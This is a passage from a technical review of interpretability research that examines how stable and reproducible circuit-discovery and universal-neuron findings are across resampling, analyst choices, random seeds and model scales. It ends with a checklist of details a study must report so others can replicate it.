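To find out where the variation comes from, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects of edges for the names task in GPT-2 Small. These effects varied a great deal from prompt to prompt, so the approximations can't be the only cause. An edge may matter a lot for one sentence and hardly at all for another. The approximations added further errors.

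They also used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. It draws a new dataset at random from the old one, so that some prompts repeat and about 37% are left out. They drew 100 such datasets, reran the whole search on each, and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. The tests covered GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the names task, subject-verb agreement and choosing a later year. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change, including resampling and rewording the prompts. When they varied several settings at once on the later-year task, no method consistently gave more stable circuits than the others.

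A better estimator can reduce some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method called CEAP and compares it with EAP-IG on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Across resamples, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and they preserved the models' behaviour about as well.

Some variation reflects real differences between prompts, however. The same study found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so it searched for each template's circuit separately. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a learned feature that seemed important for the names task as a whole but was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "Ben and Anna … Ben". Averaging over both word orders would make the feature look moderately important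 for the whole task, and resampling prompts from the same mixture would give the same misleading result each time.

### Fifteen thousand analyses of one task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices together. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write one that contradicts it.

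The study covers the names task in GPT-2 Small. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the analysis plan in advance. The analysis combined seven ways of scoring edges, seven forms of ablation, four kinds of corrupted input, four output measures, three cut-offs, two sets of prompt templates and five data-sampling seeds. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 52% of these, no circuit met the cut-off. The remaining 7,561 produced 3,218 different circuits.

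The median pair of these circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges. Two random sets of 200 edges, the median circuit size, would share about 0.3%, so the searches did find something real. But most of each circuit was specific to the choices made in finding it.

#### How often the conclusion changes

Two circuits could have different edges and still support the same general conclusion. To test this, Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short claim about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it involves few or many components. The flip rate is the probability that two analyses drawn at random give different claims:

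flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of analyses, n is the number that support a given claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. If six out of ten analyses say "early" and four say "late", the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%.

Over all the analyses, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, made in 41% of the analyses, was that the circuit is distributed and in early layers. The next most common, made in 28%, was that it is sparse and in late layers. These claims contradict each other partly because the circuits differ in size. About two-thirds of the "early, distributed" claims come from circuits with 10,000 edges, nearly a third of all the edges in the model, while many of the other circuits have only 10.

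Comparing only circuits of the same size removes this problem. The flip rate then falls to 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random circuits of matching sizes. The results behind these averages vary widely.

| Edges in the circuit | Number of analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
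| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are uninformative because any random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs in the model, and so gets the same description. Discovered circuits also all get the same description at 5,000 and 10,000 edges, and those two sizes make up more than a third of the sample. Without them, the flip rate is about 45% for discovered circuits and 70% for random ones. A circuit can therefore be clearly more stable than chance even though two analysts disagree almost half the time about where it is.

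#### Different edges, same behaviour?

If the circuits are different ways of computing the same result, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale ran each circuit alone and checked which prompts it got right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.28% of prompts, so the functional instability, the share of prompts on which they differed, was 0.3972.

Even 60% agreement may mean little, because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of prompts by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

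κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Here it was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another got right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This conclusion is stronger for some circuits than for others. The least accurate circuits scored 51%, about what guessing between the two names would give. Circuits that can't do the task will fail on different prompts anyway, so this isn't evidence of rival mechanisms. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 at larger sizes, where accuracy reached 95%, but there it mostly reflects a small number of errors. Two circuits could use the same mechanism on the prompts they both get right and still fail on different ones.

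#### Which choices matter most

Mahale also fixed one choice at a time and recalculated the overall flip rate. Fixing the output measure lowered the rate most, but only from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing the form of ablation lowered it to 70.1%, and fixing the data-sampling seed lowered it to 73.1%. A new sample of prompts could still matter, because any effect it has is hard to see while six other choices vary.

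The exact percentages depend on which analyses met the cut-off, and 52% of those analyses came from one of the four output measures. Mahale stresses that the study covers one small model and one task, and has planned a smaller replication on Pythia 160M.

### Why neurons are less stable than heads

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) directly compares large and small units in two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. These models learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein, much as a text model learns to predict words. The task was to fill in an amino acid in a protein that contains a similar stretch elsewhere.

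The search ran five times on each model, with a different data-sampling seed and 500 proteins each time. A component counted as consistent if at least four of the five runs selected it.

| Unit | Model | Selected in any run | Selected in at least four runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks | ESM-3 | 47 | 45 | 96% |
| MLP blocks | ESM-C | 35 | 32 | 91% |
| Attention heads | ESM-3 | 180 | 149 | 83% |
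| Attention heads | ESM-C | 124 | 102 | 82% |
| Neurons | ESM-3 | 9,461 | 3,394 | 36% |
| Neurons | ESM-C | 19,233 | 3,510 | 18% |

The figures for MLP blocks are weak evidence of repeatability, because each circuit includes most of the model's blocks, which leaves little room for circuits to differ. The figures for heads are stronger evidence, since a typical ESM-3 circuit includes only 158 of the model's 1,152 heads.

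The neuron percentages make the results look worse than they are, because the number of neurons selected in at least one run grows with every additional run, even if each run is fairly reliable. In ESM-3, a single run selects somewhat more than 5,000 neurons, and roughly half or more of these are consistent. In ESM-C, the share is about 40%. If the runs had picked the same numbers of neurons at random, we would expect fewer than one consistent neuron in ESM-3 and about 17 in ESM-C. So the searches reliably find a core of neurons, but each run also selects thousands of others that another run may not select.

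One likely reason for the difference is that errors partly cancel in larger units. Suppose 100 neurons each have an average effect of 1, with a standard error of 1. No single estimate is reliable, but the total effect is 100, with a standard error of only 10 if the errors are independent. A block's score is steadier than the scores of its neurons for the same reason.

ESM-3 also has far more neurons to rank, about 200,000, so many of them score nearly the same as the last one to make the list, and a small change in the data can reorder them. Pomerants and colleagues suggest two further reasons. They kept a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer, so the list included marginal neurons from layers with few important ones. Some neurons may also matter only for particular proteins and drop off the list when the sample changes.

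The choice of corrupted input affected the size of the circuit more than its core. For the main search, the researchers replaced each amino acid in the second stretch with the most similar one. When they shuffled that stretch instead, the search recovered 83% of the original neurons.

Findings about larger units are more repeatable but less specific. A finding that a certain MLP block matters will usually hold up in a repeat analysis, but it doesn't identify which of the block's thousands of neurons are responsible.

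### Repeating the random control

A matched random control needs repeating too, because a single random set can be unusual. Xu tested this in three models on an artificial copying task, in which the model sees a random token A followed by B and should predict B when A appears again. Xu removed the heads that attend to the right earlier position and, as a control, removed random heads from the same layers. The published control used one random set, and Xu then tried eight more.

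| Model | Accuracy, intact | Original random set removed | Average of eight more sets | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |

In OLMo 1B, the original random set was typical, so one draw would have been enough. In Pythia 1B, removing the original set appeared to make the model nine times as accurate, and none of the other eight sets matched that result. Xu looked for a cause but didn't find one.

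Removing the 11 chosen heads cut Pythia's accuracy to zero, but at the low end of the range for random sets, removing one set cut it to 0.65%. A researcher who had drawn only that set might have concluded that the chosen heads weren't special.

Xu recommends at least five random sets if the control has a large or unexpected effect, but considers one enough if the effect is small. Stopping at one is risky because a single small effect doesn't show how widely the effects vary. In Pythia 1B, the first random set could easily have had an unremarkable effect. Five sets are also few for a statistical test. If the chosen group were no different from a random one, it would still do more damage than all five random sets one time in six. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 random sets.

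### Keeping what recurs

Another remedy is to repeat the search on resampled data and keep only the components that recur, as Pomerants and colleagues did. Their rule, which keeps components found in at least four of five runs, is easy to apply but not very strict. A neuron with a 50% chance of being selected in each run would pass about 19% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would fail about 8% of the time. More runs would better distinguish between two such neurons.

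Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use 1,000 runs and add a mathematical guarantee. Their method works with any search procedure:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each component.
3. Include a component if the evidence shows that its selection rate is above a threshold τ, such as 95%. Exclude it if its rate of *non*-selection is above τ.
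4. Abstain on everything in between, and leave those components out of the circuit.

The guarantee concerns what would happen if someone changed up to r examples in the dataset. A changed example can affect a run only if it survives the deletion. The chance that none of the r changed examples survives is pʳ, so a component's selection rate can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If it started above τ, it stays above one half as long as

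r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, as in the main image experiments, r is 1. With p = 0.99, it is 59.

Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit stays unchanged under such edits, but they prove only that a component selected in more than 95% of runs would still be selected in more than half. Its selection rate might fall below 95%, and a second team using the same threshold would then leave it out.

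The method gives very consistent results. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 40 times for each of 100 image classes, and the average overlap between two circuits for the same class was 0.973. But all 40 repeats used the same images with new random deletions, so this figure measures the noise in the procedure, not the agreement between teams that collect their own data. In a harder test, the researchers searched again on altered or unusual images of the same classes, and certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones.

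The method was also tested on edges in GPT-2 Small. The certified circuit was as accurate as the ordinary EAP-IG circuit with 58% fewer edges on the names task and 75% fewer on the later-year task. These results use the best of several settings for each task, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The 0.973 overlap comes only from image models.

On image models, simple voting, which keeps every component selected in more than half of the 1,000 runs, produced more accurate circuits than a single search but less accurate ones than the stricter threshold.

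### Stable and wrong

A search that ignored its data would return the same neurons every time, so high agreement between runs is useful only alongside evidence that the result is correct. Some of the GPT-2 experiments come close to searching without data, because they delete 99% of a 100-prompt dataset, which leaves an average of one prompt per run.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The error was in the statistics, and repeating the same analysis on the same scans would have given the same regions. Researchers can expose this kind of error with a control in which there is nothing to find, such as training probes on random labels or sparse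 autoencoders on models with random weights.

The accuracy scores for certified image circuits have a similar weakness. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that made the model answer "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. On one set of difficult photographs, the complete model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. The circuits may have removed misleading information, as the researchers believe, or each may make the model more likely to answer with that circuit's class, whatever the picture shows. Testing the circuits on pictures of other animals would help show which explanation is right.

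A behaviour may also have more than one correct explanation by the field's current standards. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this question in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and, according to Mahale's summary, found that the explanation need not be unique. More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help researchers choose between two circuits that meet the criteria equally well. Two teams could each find a perfectly stable circuit and still disagree. To settle the disagreement, they would need an intervention for which the two circuits predict different results.

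## Repeating an analysis on separately trained models

Even when an analysis finds the same neurons on every run, the result may still be an accident of one model's training. To check, researchers repeat the analysis on a copy of the model trained with a different seed, or on a model from another family. They then need a way to decide which neurons in the two models correspond.

### Why neuron 512 has no counterpart by number

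A neuron's number within its layer is arbitrary. Before training, a layer's neurons differ only in their random starting weights, which influence what each one does after training. If neuron 512 responds to commas in one model, the comma neuron in a retrained copy could have any number, or the copy may not have one. Trott (2025) makes the same point about attention heads in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. *Measured or Real?* (2026) lists arbitrary coordinates among the obstacles to comparing training runs, and aligns the runs of an image model before comparing their individual dimensions.

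Gated neurons also have an arbitrary sign. If we reverse the signs of a gated neuron's w_in vector and its output weights, its activation changes sign but it adds the same vector to the residual stream. Two gated neurons that have the same effect can therefore have activations with a correlation of −1.

The usual way to match neurons is to run both models on the same text and correlate their activations. Researchers can also match groups of neurons by function, using the same search and the same causal test in each model. Yavuz did this with groups of 12 neurons. In all three model families tested, some groups could change the model's answer, but their internal structure varied. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer for 3 of the 10 two-step questions where the answer changed in Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. The models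 solved different questions with different degrees of confidence, which may explain some of this variation.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Much of the work on matching neurons between language models follows Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues' *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They used five GPT-2 Small models and five GPT-2 Medium models, trained with different random seeds. Within each size, they correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens.

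A high correlation isn't enough to show that two neurons match. With 98,304 neurons to choose from, the best match for any neuron will look fairly good. Two layers that carry similar information will also produce some correlation whichever directions we measure. The researchers therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. This keeps the information but mixes the neurons together. They defined

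excess correlation = average over the other models of [best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a rotated direction]

For example, if a neuron's best matches average 0.85 and its best rotated matches average 0.30, its excess is 0.55. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they say there is no principled threshold.

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
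|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia 160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

A neuron with a close match in one of the other models usually had a close match in all of them. For universal neurons in GPT-2 Medium, a neuron's correlation with its best match was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

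Gurnee and colleagues take the small shares as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. But a group can recur even if none of its members does. Suppose 10% of tokens are French, split equally among formal nouns, informal nouns, other formal words and other informal words. One model has a neuron for French nouns and another for other French words. A second model has a neuron for formal French and another for informal French. If each neuron is either on or off, any neuron in the first model has a correlation of only 0.47 with any neuron in the second. Adding the two neurons within each model gives a perfect detector of French, so the two sums have a correlation of 1. Someone comparing neurons one at a time would conclude that nothing had recurred.

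### What the recurring neurons do

Most of the universal neurons that the researchers examined had a clear interpretation, and they fell into a few families:

- **Single-token neurons**, the most common kind, respond to one word or part of a word and are mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to a letter and to tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron.
- **Previous-token neurons** respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
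- **Position neurons** respond to how far into the text a token is, and occur mainly in layers 0 to 2.
- **Syntax neurons** respond to features such as negation, plurals or verb forms.
- **Topic neurons** respond to subjects such as medicine or places in Canada.

The researchers also grouped neurons by their output weights. Neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, become increasingly common from about halfway through GPT-2 Medium. Near the end, neurons that suppress such sets outnumber those that promote them. Models trained from all five seeds have this pattern, although only about 1% of neurons count as universal. The overall organisation of the layers is therefore much more repeatable than the individual neurons.

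One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium outputs a large vector but has almost no direct effect on which words the model ranks highest. It makes the final normalisation step divide by a larger number, which brings the logits closer together and usually makes the model less certain. GPT-2 Small has a similar neuron.

Many universal neurons had near-duplicates in the same model. For example, 105 neurons responded to the marker at the start of a text. Several neurons can also promote or suppress the same words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons form an ensemble, in which the neurons make partly independent errors and their combined estimate is better than any one neuron's. This resembles the redundant voting in the "an" group, but the researchers inferred the ensemble from activations and weights and did not test the idea by removing the neurons together.

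### Does the share fall as models grow?

GPT-2 Medium has a much smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 Small, and Gurnee and colleagues considered whether the share falls as models grow. The way the score is corrected for chance could also produce such a fall. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) examined scores that compare two models' representations as a whole, not neuron by neuron. They proved that correcting such a score for chance can reverse its trend with model size if the chance level grows fast enough. They also found that the correction changed the trend in CKA, a measure of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, from 0.68 to −0.85 across LLaMA-1 models.

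Excess correlation also subtracts a baseline, so it could be distorted in a similar way. Suppose a neuron's best match is 0.80 in the smaller model and the rotated baseline is 0.25, for an excess of 0.55. A comparable neuron in the larger model has a better match, 0.82, but the baseline has risen to 0.35. Its excess is only 0.47, so it doesn't count as universal. This could help explain the GPT-2 result only if the baseline rises between the two models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small but about the same share of universal neurons as GPT-2 Medium.

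Two sizes of GPT-2 are too few to establish a trend. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compares models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. It pairs models of similar size from different families and counts two neurons as a match if each is the other's most correlated neuron. This test has no rotated baseline, so a rising baseline can't lower the count.

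The number of matches grew roughly as

matches = c × (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches, so the share falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend, and the trend also disappeared when the researchers misaligned the inputs. The count has weaknesses of its own. Two neurons can be each other's best match even if their correlation is low. If one model has two near-identical neurons and the other has one, at most one of the two gets a match. The formula also doesn't ignore sign, so it may miss some of Qwen's gated neurons.

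Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as competition for limited space. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of feature r falls as r^(−β), with β above 1. Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ, which is high if one neuron mostly carries that feature. The network chooses the scores to maximise

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings less and less benefit. The best solution is sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and 0 for the rest. For large models, the scores add up to roughly a constant times r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). If β is 2, a network with four times as many neurons has only twice as many features clean enough to recur.

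Any α below 1 corresponds to some value of β, so the fit to the curve is weak evidence for this theory. A better test is its prediction that recurring neurons become more selective in larger models while the rest do not. In Pythia, the output weights of recurring neurons became more concentrated on a few tokens as models grew, while those of other neurons showed little concentration at any size. This concentration measures only a neuron's direct effect on the vocabulary, not how many meanings it has. The theory also assumes superposition, which Cammarata disputes.

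Recurring neurons also shifted towards code and mathematics as the Pythia models grew. One in Pythia 6.9B picked out JavaScript functions from a mixture of programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98, while a non-recurring neuron that is active on JavaScript text scored 0.09. GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 3.02 on JavaScript after further training on the functions that the recurring neuron selected, compared with 3.01 for correctly labelled functions and 3.59 for a random selection. This comparison used only one neuron of each kind, so it illustrates what a recurring neuron can do but doesn't measure how the two populations differ.

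### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. They used the same excess correlation measure but compared the reference model with one other model at a time, on 5 million tokens. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the average share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 roughly doubled these shares, and raising it to 0.6 more than halved them. The share grew during training at all three thresholds.

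Most of these neurons were therefore already universal a quarter of the way through training. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and more than 90% in the last two layers. We would expect about 6% if universality at the two checkpoints were unrelated. A neuron that stayed universal may not have kept the same function, since to count as universal it only needs some close match at each checkpoint.

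Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed GPT-2 Small's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. The second result is hard to accept unless it is replicated, because it means the model can do without about 95% of its MLP neurons. By comparison, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal.

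### Fingerprints and task overlaps

*FNF* compares whole networks of neurons, whereas the universal-neuron studies match neurons one at a time. It runs two models on the same 10 passages from WikiText-2, extracts 64 networks from each model with CanICA, and averages the activity of each network's members at every token. It then calculates the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values, for all 4,096 pairs of networks, and averages each pair's correlation over the passages. The fingerprint score is the highest of these averages.

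The score was 0.949 for LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, and 0.958 for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. The two models in each pair have a common origin, so their agreement shows that networks persist through fine-tuning. It doesn't show that separate training runs produce the same networks. The study also reports that networks are consistent between Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but not between models from different families.

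The "neurons" in this result are coordinates of the residual stream. One matching pair of networks is enough for a high score. Unrelated noise would be very unlikely to reach 0.95, but a network that only tracks position in the text might reach that score in many models. A list of all the well-matched pairs would better show how much of the organisation recurs.

Han and colleagues, in contrast, found that ranking pairs of tasks by neuron overlap gives similar orders in six models from four families (an average Kendall's tau of 0.70). This is compatible with the fingerprint result because the researchers compared neurons only within each model. The example below uses invented neuron numbers to show how the same pattern of overlap can appear in separate models even when the neurons differ.

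| | Neurons for task X | Neurons for task Y | Neurons for task Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3, 8, 20 | 8, 20, 41 | 5, 17, 60 |
| Model 2 | 12, 33, 70 | 9, 33, 70 | 2, 48, 51 |

In both models, X and Y have an overlap of 0.5, and neither overlaps with Z. The models have the same relations between tasks, even if no neuron in one responds to the same text as any neuron in the other. A high tau therefore supports the claim that certain tasks share machinery in many models, but not that the models contain the same groups.

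The matches that Dravid and colleagues found between model families are also consistent with this, because a small set of selective neurons can recur while the larger networks around them differ.

### Which properties of a finding carry over

Whether two models have "the same" group depends on which of its properties we compare. Trott lists five:

| Property | The component in the other model… |
|---|---|
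| Function | does the same job |
| Position | is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Development | appears after a similar amount of training |
| Relations | interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configuration | occupies a similar region of weight or activation space |

A finding can carry over in some of these ways but not others. If another model added numbers using the same circles as Llama-3.1-8B but in a different layer, that would support Feucht and colleagues' account of the function but not the position. Trott's best example of a component that generalises is the induction head, which helps a model continue repeated sequences. These heads appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and work with heads that attend to the previous token.

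Trott tested two of the properties, position and development, on these previous-token heads. The study covers nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points during training. The text came from ten stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence with n tokens, a head's score is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives to token j when it processes token i. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

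The highest score in each model rose at a similar time in every seed, between about 500 and 2,000 training steps. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance across all seeds and sizes. The position of the heads varied much more. Larger models developed the heads earlier and faster, and reached higher scores.

The higher peak may be partly due to the number of heads, because the maximum of a larger set tends to be higher. The models' shared training schedule may also partly explain the similar timing. The study measures where heads attend, but not whether the model uses the information at those positions. Trott accepts that attention patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence of function.

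### Models with several seeds and checkpoints

Repeating an analysis this way is often impractical because few models are available in versions trained from different random seeds. Gurnee and colleagues used small models because training many large ones is expensive, and the largest model in Trott's study has 410 million parameters. Meta has released only one training run of Llama-3.1-8B, which contains the "an" group and the 28 addition neurons, so nobody outside Meta can check whether another seed would have produced them.

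Comparing model families is a partial substitute for comparing models trained from different seeds. Finding the same group in a model with different training data and a different architecture is stronger evidence of generality than finding it across seeds. Failing to find it is harder to interpret, because the data, tokenizer, architecture or seed could be responsible.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that most circuit studies cover one model, and often one checkpoint. They also point out that averaging over seeds treats whatever is specific to one seed as noise, which is a choice about what to explain. That choice is reasonable for a theory of how language models learn grammar, but not for an audit of one deployed model, where an accident of training may be what matters.

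Checkpoints from one training run are easier to obtain than models trained from different seeds. In 2024, Tigges and others followed several circuits, including one for subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. According to Trott, the circuits developed along similar paths at each size. Biderman and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the high-level mechanisms were consistent, though the particular components could differ. Later studies showed a similar pattern, with functions and timing recurring more reliably than individual components.

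OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, also has public checkpoints and training data. Xu found groups of attention heads with above-chance causal effects in both OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, a match by function across two model families. Because Xu used only one training run from each family, the result doesn't show whether such groups recur across random seeds.

### What others need to repeat a study

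Other teams can repeat a neuron study only if the report includes the following details.

| What to report | Why | Example or public source |
|---|---|---|
| Model and revision | Up to a fifth of universal neurons lose that status between checkpoints | Hugging Face, a public repository of models and their checkpoints |
| Hook point: where in the model, and at which token, the researchers read or change activity | "Neuron" can mean an activation, an MLP output coordinate or a residual stream coordinate | TransformerLens, an open-source library with standard names for these places |
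| Prompts | Different sentence templates can activate different circuits | The Natural Stories Corpus, which Trott used |
| Neuron indices, with a description of each neuron | The numbers identify neurons in the same model, and the descriptions help to find counterparts in others | Gurnee and colleagues' layer and neuron numbers |
| Ablation values | Zeroing and resampling the same 12 neurons gave Yavuz opposite results | The replacement values, or the text used to compute them |
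| Thresholds, fixed in advance | Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the share of universal neurons from 11.3% to 2.4% | Yavuz's written rules, with a list of every later change |
| Controls | Large sets of neurons do damage whatever their function, and large searches always find some match | Random neurons from the same layers, rotated activations, untrained networks |
| Seeds for training, sampling and controls | Each governs a different source of variation | Pythia, and Stanford's GPT-2 models on Hugging Face |
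| Code and numerical precision | Small differences in arithmetic can look like effects | Public repositories on GitHub |

Yavuz measured the effect of numerical precision by repeating some interventions with a different batch size. In a low-precision number format, the results differed by as much as 0.5 logits, enough to hide or imitate a weak interaction between two neurons.

TransformerLens can rescale a model's weights when it loads them. This can leave the model's predictions unchanged but still change comparisons between weight vectors, so a report should include the loading settings.

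Several of the studies above have public code on GitHub. Gurnee and colleagues' code is in universal-neurons, Trott's is in mechinterp_generalizability, and the code for *FNF* is in LLM_ACTIVATION. Gurnee and colleagues also name the exact GPT-2 Medium model behind most of their neuron numbers, arwen-gpt2-medium-x21.
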